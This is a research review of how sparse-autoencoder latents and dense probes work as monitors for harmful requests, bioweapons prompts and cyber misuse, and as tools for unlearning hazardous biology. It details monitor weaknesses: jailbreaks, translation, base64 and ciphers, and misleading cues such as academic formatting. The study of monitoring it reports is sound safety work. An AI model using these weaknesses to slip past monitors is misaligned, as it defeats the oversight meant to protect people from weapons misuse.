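In the policy-violation dataset, the two examples in a pair have the same content and differ only in the clause. In one pair, the content is a request for a man's credit card details and the model's response. The question in the first example is whether the response violates a clause on privacy, and in the second, whether it violates a clause on violence. A probe that detects only harm cannot tell the two examples apart, because their content is equally harmful.

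A linear probe can't do the matching by itself either. Consider a privacy case and a violence case, each scored by adding one score for the content and another for the clause. The scores of the two correct matches would add up to the same total as those of the two mismatches, so the probe couldn't rank both matches above both mismatches. Its success suggests that the model has already compared the content with the clause.

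An SAE latent's meaning stays fixed when policies change. But if the model's context includes the current policy along with the conversation, a latent for "the content matches the clause" could in principle work under many policies. Ordinary conversations don't include the policy text, so the monitor would need to run the model again with it added.

The test is coarser than its name suggests because its clauses are 46 broad categories from public moderation datasets, such as cybercrime and animal abuse. Matching topics is often enough to succeed. The test does not check whether activations reflect an exemption for parody or a narrower definition of weapons. The test contents are new, but the clauses also appear in the training data.

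The labels are also probably noisier than in the other datasets. For 39% of the examples, they come from human votes in which most annotators chose the violated clause and none chose the other. For another 45%, the source lists the categories that a response violates, and Wu and Wei treat any unlisted category as not violated. If a source listed a hacking request under cybercrime but mistakenly omitted privacy, a pair using the privacy clause would be mislabeled. The remaining labels come from a mix of human annotations, judgments by language models and artificial refusals. Wu and Wei suggest this noise may explain why the power law fits this dataset less well, and it could also account for part of the 0.064 error floor.

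### Probes in production and on expert questions

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) built the CC++ probe, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, to stop people from using Claude to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The probe reads every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a slower classifier, a fine-tuned language model. For a month, the team ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it block anything. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the slower classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05%.

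The probe alone nearly matched a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5 at stopping attacks. At a threshold that flagged 0.1% of ordinary conversations, about 1.4% of roughly 7,000 recorded attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded. But the probe flagged harmless scientific requests, which are the hard negatives for a weapons policy, more often than the separate classifiers did.

He, Sel and colleagues (2026) trace such false alarms to probes that rely on a few high-scoring tokens (*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*). They trained a probe that averages the scores of the eight most suspicious 16-token windows in an exchange, so that one alarming word counts for less. At a 1% false-positive rate, their probe caught about 36% more harmful exchanges than strong earlier probes that score text as it arrives.

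The remaining errors depend heavily on the choice of harmless examples. On Llama-3.1-8B, with ordinary conversations as the harmless examples, the new probe scored 0.96 on AUROC restricted to false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10%. It scored 0.68 on a set of harmful and harmless biology conversations. The harmful examples also differed between the two sets, so the harder harmless examples may not explain the whole drop.

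The researchers also wrote 448 innocent prompts that mention dangerous agents, such as crossword clues and translation requests. All the probes and a fine-tuned language model did worse on these, so the problem isn't unique to probes. The new probe correctly passed a novelist's question about naming a fictional disease "Neo-Ebola", a question that an earlier probe had flagged. But most probes wrongly flagged players' requests for advice on Plague Inc., a game about spreading a disease.

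Cybersecurity poses a similar problem because attackers and defenders use many of the same techniques. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) treats techniques such as network scanning as harmful only when the purpose is malicious. With its threshold set to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in a validation set, the paper's probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages in new conversations, compared with 72.7% for a language model reading the text. The probe is a small neural network with a memory of earlier tokens, so it may combine clues that no single token's activations contain together. Its success is therefore weaker evidence that a latent could carry the distinction.

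### What a successful probe leaves open

A probe can still rely on patterns that happen to fit its training data. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), probes for harmful inputs were over 98% accurate on data similar to their training data but lost 15 to 99 percentage points on other kinds. Kramár, Engels and colleagues found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) that probes trained on short inputs did poorly on long ones. They designed new probes to handle long inputs before Google deployed probes in Gemini.

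An experiment with ciphers gives better evidence that probes can respond to meaning. He, Sel and colleagues tested their probe on requests in five ciphers that Llama-3.1-8B could not read, and its AUROC was only 0.61 to 0.64. After they fine-tuned the model to read each cipher, the same probe reached 0.97 to 0.99 without retraining. The enciphered requests were the same both times, so the improvement must have come from a change in how the model represented them.

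A probe trained with labels shows only that the information is recoverable, and the model may not use it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers would have to change the activations along the probe's direction and see whether the model's behavior changed, much as Chanin and colleagues removed the S direction from the activations for "short".

A successful probe also doesn't show that the model represents harm as one concept. The probe could combine one cue for counterfeiting, another for poisoning and hundreds more, in which case an SAE would have no shared direction to learn. Wu and Wei kept each general-harm pair entirely in the training set or the test set, but did not hold out whole kinds of harm. If a probe trained without any counterfeiting requests still classified them correctly, that would be better evidence of a shared direction.

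Wu and Wei did not test an SAE on their pairs, and no later work appears to have done so. The dense probes' errors are a useful benchmark for such a test, but not a strict limit, because SAE latents involve a nonlinear step that could in principle help separate the pairs. On the truth dataset, replacing the last-token probe with a small neural network made almost no difference on average, so any gain from that step may be small.

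## Experiments on detecting harmful intent with sparse latents

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported an attempt to detect harmful requests, a task similar to Wu and Wei's, using a few SAE latents. They trained probes on one set of requests and tested them on requests of a different kind, where they expected sparse probes to have an advantage. A dense probe can use thousands of numbers, so it may pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless training examples. They reasoned that a probe limited to a few latents, for concepts such as danger or violence, would be less likely to do so.

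### Disguised requests and harmless look-alikes

The probes' task was to classify the user's intent, regardless of how the model responded. A harmful request was still labeled harmful even if it came with a jailbreak and the model complied.

The harmful training examples came from HarmBench, a public collection of requests used to test safeguards, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. The team added jailbreaks, mostly role-play framings, to harmful requests so that some of the requests no longer looked harmful.

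They also made hard negatives by leaving a harmful text intact and changing what the user wanted done with it, so a detector that reacts to alarming words would flag them. A user might ask how many words are in "Tell me how to print fake banknotes". In another version, the harmful text appeared in a numbered list of otherwise harmless instructions, and the user told the model to ignore that item.

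The out-of-distribution (OOD) test used different sources. Its harmful requests came from AdvBench, and its harmless ones included requests that models often refuse by mistake. It also included two new jailbreaks. Its hard negatives were requests to repeat a text in capitals or list synonyms for its key words, rather than to count words or ignore an item. There were 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 OOD examples.

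All the probes used layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, about halfway through the model, where results were most reliable. Taking each latent's maximum over all tokens worked only slightly better than taking its value at the token that marks the end of the user's message. Smith and colleagues suspect that the model gathers information about harmful content at that token.

### Dense probes transferred and sparse ones did worse

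The dense probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the OOD data. Single latents did much worse and could not fit even the training data, so no latent in the dictionary worked as a general detector of harmful intent.

The post's summary says about 20 latents are needed to fit the training data, but in its detailed results, five or more close all but a small part of the gap to the dense probe. Both can be true if five latents fit the data fairly well and a nearly perfect fit takes about 20. Neither figure applies to new kinds of requests. Sparse probes with up to 50 latents still transferred less well than the dense probe, although the team had predicted the opposite.

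A score of 0.999 leaves little room for failure on the hard negatives. If they made up a tenth of the harmless OOD examples, the AUROC on them alone would have to be at least 0.99. But other harmless requests can be more difficult. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested linear probes for harmful requests on models from four families. On an independent set of prompts, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. Some of these false alarms may come from the threshold, because a threshold set on one dataset did not transfer to another, a problem that AUROC doesn't measure.

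### What the reconstruction loses

Smith and colleagues also trained a dense probe on the reconstruction. Compared with the probe on the original activations, its performance was lower by these amounts:

| Data | Original dictionary | After chat fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.0009 | 0.0013 |
| Test, same kind as training | 0.0018 | 0.0024 |
| OOD | 0.048 | 0.039 |

Using the reconstruction instead of the original activations makes a negligible difference on familiar requests, but lowers the AUROC from 0.999 to about 0.95 on the OOD requests. If the scores form two bell curves of equal width, as in the earlier calculations, a monitor that flagged 1% of harmless OOD requests would catch about 98% of harmful ones from the original activations, but only about 51% from the reconstruction.

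The researchers take this as a sign that the SAE discards relevant information. That is the most natural explanation, but the reconstruction might instead retain the distinction in a form that the probe did not learn from the training examples. Training a probe on reconstructions of some OOD requests and testing it on the rest could distinguish between these explanations.

### Fine-tuning the dictionary on conversations

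The team suspected that its dictionaries were at a disadvantage because they had not been trained on real conversations. Google DeepMind had trained the Gemma Scope dictionaries for chat models on ordinary text formatted as user messages, without the models' own replies. The researchers therefore trained new dictionaries only on conversations and, separately, continued training existing ones on conversations. Both approaches helped about equally, so the researchers recommend the second, which is easier. Google DeepMind later used it for Gemma Scope 2.

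Chat fine-tuning closed about half the gap between sparse and dense probes. The best single latent improved significantly and in some cases came close to the dense probe on the OOD data, but the loss from probing the reconstruction fell by only about a fifth, from 0.048 to 0.039. Fine-tuning may therefore have helped more by concentrating the relevant information in fewer latents than by recovering information the dictionary had lost.

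Further changes made no clear difference. One variation reset some of the latents at random before fine-tuning, in case all of them already represented other concepts. Another added the probes' training prompts to the fine-tuning text, sometimes repeating them. Theory suggests that more examples of a rare concept should make a latent for it more likely, so the second result is somewhat discouraging. However, the fine-tuning was short compared with the original training, and the results were noisy enough to hide a modest gain.

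### Why the sparse probes fell short

The researchers offer several explanations and think a mixture of them is probably responsible. The most serious for the whole approach is that harmful intent may not be a simple function of a few concepts. A dense probe might then succeed by adding up many separate cues, both here and on Wu and Wei's pairs. This is consistent with the failure of single latents and the improvement with larger sets. Harmful intent could also be a vague category that depends on who assigned the labels, but then it would be surprising that a dense probe transferred so well between collections.

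The model may also contain the right concepts, but the SAE may have learned them imperfectly. Chat fine-tuning supports this explanation, because it produced better single latents from the same model and the same kind of dictionary. Experiments on artificial data also support it. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated activations from 16,384 known concepts, with correlations and hierarchies like those expected in language. They trained five SAE designs with 4,096 latents each and measured how well each latent detected its best-matching concept. None of the designs was perfect, even though every concept had its own direction and the data met the assumptions on which SAEs rest.

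The dictionary may also lack some of the directions that a detector needs, so a sparse probe would have to approximate them with the latents it has. The main evidence for this is that probes do worse on the dictionary's reconstruction than on the original activations. But if five latents nearly suffice on familiar requests, missing directions can't be the only cause unless they matter mostly for unfamiliar requests.

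Finally, an SAE can learn accidental patterns as well as meaningful ones, and a sparse probe may rely on either. In an early version of the experiment, a latent that responded to question marks was one of the best at separating the two classes, because Alpaca contained questions and the harmful examples were all instructions. The team removed this and other formatting differences before the final comparison. The cleaner data presumably helped the dense probe too, so the comparison doesn't measure one benefit of readable latents, which is that they can expose flaws in a dataset.

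In a discussion of the post, Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, argued that sparse probes might not transfer better even with a perfect SAE. On this view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on only a few understandable concepts, not whether the SAE had found the right concepts. One of the study's authors replied that a slightly worse result would have been acceptable, but that a large gap implied the SAE had failed to find the right concepts. People also care about detecting harmful intent, so a method that does badly at it is less useful whatever the reason.

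A commenter in the same discussion suggested that the SAE might have found the model's own version of harmful intent, which could differ slightly from the labels' version. A fairer test would then be whether latents predict the model's behavior, such as a refusal. This could explain the result, but it wouldn't help a company enforce its policy, because the policy defines which requests count as harmful.

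### The same comparison on 113 tasks

A single task might happen to suit SAEs badly. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison on 113 binary classification tasks. Some involve toxic chat messages, hate speech or spam, but most have nothing to do with safety, such as telling front-page headlines from those on later pages. The two studies are not fully independent, because they share two authors, Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda.

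The researchers ran the main experiments on Gemma 2 9B with the Gemma Scope dictionaries and repeated the core ones on Llama 3.1 8B. For each task, they chose the 16 or 128 latents whose average strength differed most between the two classes and used logistic regression to fit a linear probe on them. They compared these sparse probes with five methods on the raw activations: logistic regression with and without compressing the activations first, nearest neighbors, decision trees and small neural networks.

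To measure the practical value of SAE probes, they imitated someone who tries several methods and keeps the one that does best on validation data. They then added SAE probes to the options and checked whether the chosen method did better on test data. With plenty of balanced data, this process selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance was slightly lower than without SAE probes.

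The researchers had expected this. They thought that latents would be more useful when a dense probe is hard to train, so they created four difficult settings:

- **Scarce data:** between 2 and 1,024 training examples.
- **Unbalanced classes:** positive examples made up between 5% and 95% of the data.
- **Wrong labels:** they flipped up to half of the training labels at random.
- **Changed texts:** on eight tasks, the test examples differed from the training examples, for instance in language or in the spelling of names.

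The first three settings resemble problems a safety team would face, since confirmed harmful requests are rare and reviewers disagree. SAE probes did not improve average performance in those settings at any level of difficulty, even though the procedure picked them for up to 40 tasks. For wrong labels and changed texts, validation data would have been misleading, so the researchers compared logistic regression directly with a single SAE probe. The SAE probes often transferred worse than logistic regression to the changed texts.

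One of these failures occurred because a latent's description was too broad. The latent, described as "mentions of living rooms", detected whether a sentence contained the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 after translation into French. It did not fire on the French phrase at all, and it fired less strongly in all the other languages tested than in English. Not every latent has this limitation, since the Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet fired in several languages. But a monitor that relied on an English-only latent would miss requests that users translated into another language.

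The researchers also checked whether accidental patterns explained the poor transfer. For three of the tasks, they had a language model rank eight latents by relevance and dropped the least relevant ones. This raised the AUROC on changed texts by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, far less than the probes had lost. On the third task, identifying politicians, they concluded that the probe needed all eight latents. At least on these tasks, latents that did not generalize were a bigger problem than irrelevant ones.

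### Width made little difference

Dictionaries of 16,000, 131,000 and a million latents gave similar results. On average, the narrower ones did very slightly better, and having more latents active per token helped more than having more latents in total. This weakens the hope that wider dictionaries draw finer distinctions. Gao and colleagues found that wider dictionaries generally helped on GPT-2 small, but they looked for the best single latent. A probe that can combine 16 or 128 latents may not need any one of them to be as specific.

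In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) saw a similar pattern when they trained spam detectors with very few examples of spam. A dictionary of 262,000 latents did worse than one of 16,000. The wider dictionary also had fewer latents active on each token, 259 compared with 408, so width may not have been the cause.

Both the DeepMind study and the 113-task comparison used layer 20 for every task. Kantamneni and colleagues chose it because methods using raw activations did best there. This choice could put SAEs at a disadvantage, and a latent for a particular distinction could be clearer in another layer. Tyagi and Heimersheim also used one layer per model, and they list this as a limitation because nobody knows in advance which layer represents a concept best. Testing a single layer weakens any general conclusion about SAEs, but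 it isn't evidence that they would outperform other methods at other layers.

### Why early positive results faded

Anthropic had earlier reported that SAE probes had a small advantage on questions about biological weapons. Its researchers took each latent's maximum over all tokens, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues used only the last token. When Kantamneni's team also tried the maximum, the share of tasks on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%.

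This comparison was unfair, though, because the SAE probes could now use the whole text while the dense probes still used only one token. The researchers added an attention probe, a dense probe that learns how much to weight each token, and the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%. These figures come from few tasks. The paper describes a random sample of 60, but the percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46.

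In a blog post about the paper, Kantamneni and Engels write that they wanted SAEs to outperform other methods and repeatedly found promising results, but these disappeared once they worked as hard on the other methods. They also compared eight SAE designs published between 2023 and 2024 and found only a slight upward trend, which could be due to chance.

A study at OpenAI was more favorable, and its data are closer to a real safety policy. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) used 2,610 passages that experts had labeled for categories such as harassment and violence. They trained a dictionary of 512,000 latents on GPT-4o activations, using data that included 7.7 billion tokens of conversations. Probes on the maximum strengths of about 1,000 latents did better than probes on raw activations. For harassment, ten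 latents were competitive when there was enough training data, which suggests that a few latents are sometimes enough to detect a policy category.

That lead might also shrink against an attention probe, since the raw-activation probes only read the last token or took each activation value's maximum across tokens. Asking the model about the category and then probing its activations worked at least as well as the SAE probes and needed fewer labels. The SAE probes also transferred worse than simple dense probes in two of four tests, including one from English to other languages. Success at detecting a category such as violence does not show that latents can tell a violent story from a violent plan, because the category concerns what a passage contains and could include both.

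*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, concludes that positive and negative results need not contradict each other, because the studies differ in how they combine tokens, choose latents and train classifiers. To settle this, researchers would need to hold the model, layer, data and tuning effort fixed and change these choices one at a time.

A sparse probe may also miss good latents. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) compared latents with dense probes at detecting whether a question was answerable. On familiar data, the best latents were about 80% accurate, compared with 90% for dense probes. Results on other datasets varied widely, but a few latents transferred well, sometimes where the dense probes failed. A safety team would still have to identify those latents before a new kind of request arrived.

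### Newer dictionaries and a different way to read them

Results from 2026 mostly confirm the earlier ones. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduced a design that clearly outperformed other SAEs on a standard benchmark but was only marginally better on the 113 tasks.

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, investigated which part of an SAE is responsible. An SAE computes all its latents in a single step, with an encoder trained on typical text. Older methods search, over many small steps, for the few directions that best add up to each activation. This search is slower but does not depend on which concepts usually occur together.

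The researchers built artificial activations from up to 10,000 concepts and kept certain combinations out of the training data. These new combinations resemble a familiar harmful request presented in an unfamiliar way. When the researchers gave the search method the true directions, a classifier on its output was about 97% accurate on the new combinations, however many concepts there were. With directions learned by an SAE, the method did hardly better than the SAE's own encoder. The learned directions were wrong, which supports the view that SAEs learn concepts imperfectly.

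Learning the directions with older methods worked well only on a small scale. With up to 500 concepts, the resulting classifier was 92% accurate on new combinations of concepts, compared with 83% for a dense probe, but with thousands of concepts it was less accurate than the dense probe. On real activations from Gemma 2 2B, the older method averaged 95.8% across eight ordinary classification tasks, compared with 95.6% for a dense probe and 94.6% for an SAE. None of those tasks involved new combinations of concepts, so the largest benefit in the artificial data remains untested in language models.

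The original result most relevant to safety came from the harmful-intent experiment, which these studies did not repeat with Gemma Scope 2 or with dictionaries of tens of millions of latents.

### Finding unknown concepts instead of detecting known ones

After the harmful-intent experiment and similar disappointments elsewhere, the DeepMind team gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority. It did not abandon SAEs, partly because they had helped find flaws in data.

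Kantamneni and colleagues found flaws in a widely used dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. One latent seemed to detect bad grammar but often disagreed with the labels. They had three language models judge 1,000 sentences, and the models' majority vote disagreed with 25% of the labels. On the sentences with apparently wrong labels, the latent did better than a dense probe trained on the original labels. In another dataset, a latent for punctuation separated human-written from AI-written text, because the AI text more often ended with a period.

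The researchers later found that dense probes could also be used to find both problems, for example by running a probe on a large body of text and reading the highest-scoring passages. Kantamneni and Engels still consider SAEs considerably easier to use for this, because tools for browsing named latents already exist. They also think a flaw might go unnoticed in a dense probe if it was only the probe's second or third most important cue.

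Peng and colleagues generalize from this difference, arguing that SAEs have mostly disappointed when researchers specified a concept in advance and tried to detect or change it. Besides the 113 tasks, they cite a test on 500 concepts in which four other methods, including simply asking a language model, outperformed the SAE. They think SAEs have done better when researchers did not know which concept they were looking for. In one study, researchers used latents to identify features of chatbot replies that predicted human ratings, and found that raters often preferred toxic replies.

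Mistakes also matter less in this kind of search than in a monitor, where every miss lets a harmful request through. If a latent suggests that headlines about protests attract more readers, a researcher can label the headlines directly and check, so it does little harm if the latent missed some of them.

Proponents of this argument acknowledge its limits, noting that positive results on known concepts are increasing and that some researchers consider those tasks the most important. Safety policies mostly name their categories in advance, so monitoring for them is a known-concept task, where SAEs have done worse. A safety team could still use latents to learn why its classifier flags prop makers, and then correct the training data.

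Marks also sees a use for latents in an intermediate case, where a team knows about a misleading cue but lacks the data to remove it. Suppose every harmless request about banknotes in a training set mentioned a theater. A team could train a probe on latents and exclude the ones for theaters, without collecting requests from prop makers that don't mention a theater. Marks and colleagues had done something similar with gender in a classifier that guessed people's professions from short biographies. Deleting gendered words from the text was later found to work well too, which made Marks less confident that the method would succeed on harder problems.

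Another participant in the discussion doubted that such cases would be common, because a team with the resources to study latents could usually create the missing data. That seems likely for many policy categories, since Wu and Wei obtained many matched pairs from Claude.

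## Legitimate and harmful biology and chemistry

A detector can do well on a mixed set of harmful requests and still fail in fields such as biology, where legitimate and harmful users sound most alike. A vaccine developer and a would-be attacker may ask about the same virus in the same technical vocabulary, so topic and wording do little to help a monitor distinguish them.

### Classifiers for bioweapons prompts

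In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic tried to separate harmful from harmless prompts related to biological weapons, in work they described as preliminary. They compared linear classifiers that read SAE latents with linear classifiers that read raw activations, both from the model's middle layer. They trained the classifiers on synthetic prompts and tested them on several other synthetic sets and one set written by people. They used two models, a small 18-layer research model and Claude 3 Sonnet with a dictionary of a million latents.

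On the synthetic prompts, latents did about as well as raw activations or slightly better, as long as the classifier used each latent's maximum over the whole prompt. On the human-written prompts, using only the last token worked better than taking the maximum for the small model, and raw activations did slightly better than latents for Claude 3 Sonnet.

The researchers were not sure why. They suggest overfitting as one possible explanation, because taking the maximum gives the classifier about 100 times as many active latents per prompt, and some of these may track quirks of the synthetic text. The human-written set is probably closer to the text a monitor would process, and the latents had no advantage on that set.

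Latents had their clearest advantage on prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or converted into base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. They reached an AUROC of 0.96 on these prompts, compared with 0.90 for raw activations. If the scores for harmful and harmless prompts form bell curves of equal width, a monitor that flagged 1% of the harmless prompts would catch about 56% of the harmful ones with latents and 30% with raw activations. The gap was smaller on the original versions of the prompts.

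In one example, a biology student asked about the long-term complications of pneumonia, once in standard English and once in misspelled shorthand. The raw-activation classifier gave the two versions different labels, but the latent classifier labeled both harmless. This advantage may not be general, since in the later tests by Kantamneni and colleagues and at OpenAI, SAE probes often transferred worse to other languages than dense probes did.

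The team also trained decision trees, which classify a prompt through a short series of yes-or-no questions about latents. These were less accurate than the linear classifiers but much easier to read. A simplified tree used just three latents, one for contagious or dangerous pathogens and two for technical questions about handling and spreading them, so a reviewer could quickly see why it flagged a prompt. But all three latents describe the prompt's topic, so a scientist who studies how infections spread in hospitals could be flagged just as an attacker would.

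### A latent for academic formatting

The linear classifiers relied partly on evidence that a prompt was harmless. One latent with a large weight toward the harmless class fired on instructions about academic formatting, such as a word count or italics for headings. It was active in 10–15% of the prompts in three of the synthetic sets, and most of the prompts it fired on were harmless.

Asking for a paper in academic style does not make a request safer, though the model may well have learned that people who do so usually mean no harm. The classifier was easy to mislead because it had learned what legitimate requests tend to look like.

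The classifier on raw activations was just as easy to mislead this way, so it had evidently learned the same cue. The latents made it possible to find the fault but did not cause it. When the researchers looked for weaknesses using the most heavily weighted raw activations instead, they found mainly polite thanks at the end of a prompt, which affected both classifiers far less. The question-mark latent in the harmful-intent study similarly exposed a flaw in training data.

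Removing the latent and retraining made the classifier worse on most of the synthetic sets and neither better nor worse on the human-written prompts. A team that tested its monitor only on synthetic data would therefore have had a reason to keep the cue. Relying on academic style could also disadvantage some legitimate users, since the classifier could treat a student's plain question about a pathogen as more suspicious than the same question written by a professor in the style of a journal.

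### What the dictionary left unexplained

Bricken and colleagues also tested the residual, the part of the activations that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. They trained a classifier on the residual alone and gave its predictions to the classifier trained on latents as an additional input. This closed the gap where latents had done worse than raw activations.

That suggests the dictionary lost some information needed to recognize harmful prompts. But the residual alone did about as well as the latents or the raw activations, which is surprising if it contains only what the latents missed. The researchers suggest that it also contains faint copies of what the latents captured, because the sparsity penalty makes every latent activate a little too weakly.

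The loss function from earlier shows how this happens. Suppose a concept adds an arrow of length 1 and has its own latent. Training then picks the strength $f$ that minimizes

$$(1-f)^2 + \lambda f,$$

which is $f = 1 - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the latent fires at 0.95 and the remaining 0.05 stays in the residual. A linear classifier can multiply that remainder by 20 and recover the concept, unless other signals in the residual drown it out. The residual's success is therefore only weak evidence that concepts are missing from the dictionary.

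Some later dictionaries avoid this weakness. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) measured almost no such shrinkage in Gemma Scope, which determines whether a latent is active separately from how strongly it fires. The harmful-intent study's probes still did worse on Gemma Scope's reconstructions of unfamiliar requests, so shrinkage probably does not explain that loss.

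### Dictionaries with more biology or chemistry

Bricken and colleagues added extra biology to the text on which they trained their dictionaries, up to 90% of the mix in one case. This improved the latent classifiers on every test set except the human-written one. The frequency rule from the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries explains why the extra biology could help. If biology makes up 1% of ordinary text and a developer raises its share to 90%, every biological concept becomes 90 times as common, and much rarer concepts can get their own latents.

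O'Neill and colleagues trained dictionaries only on medical text, about 195,000 exam and research questions. On Gemma 2 models, these explained 15–20% more of the variance in activations for medical text than Gemma Scope did. The medical dictionaries' latents were also more specific. One responded to infectious mononucleosis and another to the hair cells of the inner ear, while Gemma Scope latents that fired on the same kind of text included ones for the word "often" and for forms of "get". Dictionary size may explain part of this difference, since the comparison of how well latents could be explained used a medical dictionary with about 65,000 latents and a Gemma Scope dictionary with about 32,000.

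A cheaper option is to keep a general dictionary and add to it. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, trained a second, small SAE on whatever the first one failed to reconstruct in chemistry text. The combined reconstruction is

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \hat{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{general}} + \hat{\mathbf{e}}_{\text{chemistry}},$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{e}}_{\text{chemistry}}$ is the small SAE's estimate of the error. For Qwen2.5-7B, the general dictionary explained 72% of the variance on ordinary text but only 57% on chemistry. Adding 1,024 chemistry latents raised the second figure to 72% and hardly changed the first. Retraining the whole dictionary on chemistry reached 84% there, but its score on ordinary text fell to 45%.

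The new latents covered subjects such as the stability of compounds and the chemistry of hydrogen. The general dictionary often had no similar latents. For example, its closest match to the hydrogen latent concerned personal relationships.

Neither study tested whether the latents separate legitimate from harmful requests, and adding more text from a field to the training data may not be enough to make them do so. The added text makes rare substances and diseases more common in the data, but it makes harmful purposes more common only if it includes people who have them, and medical exams include very few such people.

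The training objective is another obstacle, because an SAE's loss falls only slightly when it captures a concept that adds a small vector to the activations. *Neuralyzing the Trace* (Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji, 2026) compared the energy of background and target text, meaning the average squared length of what each adds to the activations. In a test with questions about individual authors, the three strongest directions in the background text had about 329 times as much energy as the three strongest directions left in the target text after the researchers removed that background. By this measure, capturing all of the target would reduce the loss no more than capturing another 0.3% of the background. The difference between a legitimate and a harmful question about one virus could be similarly small compared with everything the two questions share.

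Zehavi and colleagues therefore changed the training objective so that part of their dictionary learns to give similar latents to different texts about one author and dissimilar latents to other texts. This isolated the targets much better than a standard SAE did. However, the method needs labeled examples of each target, while one of the main attractions of SAEs is that they don't need labels. The researchers did not test the method on biology.

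### Removing knowledge as a causal test

Unlearning, which removes particular knowledge from a trained model, can test whether the model itself uses the latents that a classifier relies on. If some latents represent hazardous biology and others ordinary biology, suppressing the hazardous ones should make the model get dangerous questions wrong but still answer harmless ones correctly.

Most of these experiments measure hazardous knowledge with the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP-Bio), a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions with four options each, so guessing gives 25%. The usual baseline is RMU, a method that retrains a model so that hazardous text produces scrambled activations and other text produces the same activations as before.

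In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) began with a single latent in a small Gemma model. It fired on ordinary biology text about evolution, mutation and adaptation. They tested it on a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. When they set the latent to zero, the model still chose the right answer with a probability above 0.99. The answer changed only when they forced the latent to a large negative value. At about −20, the model chose a wrong answer with an equally high probability.

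This is weak evidence that the latent held the knowledge, because if it had, switching it off should have been enough. A clamp of −20 is nearly twice the size of the latent's strongest natural firing and has the opposite sign, so it pushes the activations somewhere they would not normally go. The model may fail because of this disturbance, with the latent mainly determining when it happens.

Farrell and colleagues tested whether the biology latents' own directions mattered by intervening when those latents activated but pushing along random directions. In Gemma 2 2B, random directions removed much less knowledge, so the latents' directions did matter. In the older Gemma 2B, random directions worked just as well.

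By suppressing 10 to 50 latents at once, the researchers could match RMU's removal of hazardous knowledge, but with similar or larger side effects on general exam questions about history, geography, computer science and human aging. They chose the latents by comparing bioweapons-related text with Wikipedia articles. That method would also select a latent for biology in general, and the exam questions would barely measure the damage from suppressing it.

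The longest option is the right answer in 42% of the benchmark's questions. Gemma 2B answered 172 questions correctly in every possible order of the options, and it could answer 39 of those without seeing the question. A drop in score can therefore reflect lost test-taking habits as well as lost knowledge of biology.

### Intervening only when the whole text looks hazardous

Two studies from 2025 reduced the side effects by intervening less often. In *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025) chose latents that fire on hazardous biology and rarely on safe biology, a more relevant comparison than Wikipedia. In their most effective version, if any of ten such latents fires above a small threshold, the method forces a different latent, associated with refusals, to a large negative value. The model's score on WMDP-Bio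 fell almost to chance.

The latent that the method changes has no particular connection with biology, so this result is weak evidence of where the model stores its hazardous knowledge. It suggests that ten latents can detect the benchmark's subject matter. The method also lowered the general exam score by more than three points, while RMU left it intact.

Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, base the decision on the whole text. They compute the share of tokens on which at least one selected latent is active:

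$$\rho(x) = \frac{\text{tokens with an active hazardous latent}}{\text{all tokens in the text}}$$

If $\rho(x)$ is higher than in 95% of ordinary texts, the method suppresses the selected latents throughout the text. Otherwise it leaves the model unchanged, so a single stray firing no longer triggers suppression. Accuracy on the WMDP-Bio questions that the original model reliably got right fell to 30%, compared with 50% for RMU and 59% for the method of Farrell and colleagues. The model kept 99% of its accuracy on general questions.

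As before, the general questions for this test included no biology. In another of the paper's experiments, the researchers searched a public catalog of latent descriptions for the word "Biology" and used 20 relevant latents as the trigger. With a suitable threshold, this also outperformed RMU. A guardrail can therefore excel on this benchmark by reacting to biology as a whole, which would make it useless to a hospital.

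The same method did better than that suggests when the texts were more alike. In a test on BBC news articles, where the material to forget and the material to keep came from the same source, the method removed 98% of what the model knew about the first set and reduced performance on the second by only 4%. So a trigger made of latents can sometimes separate similar texts, at least when researchers have examples of both kinds.

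### Side effects on ordinary biology

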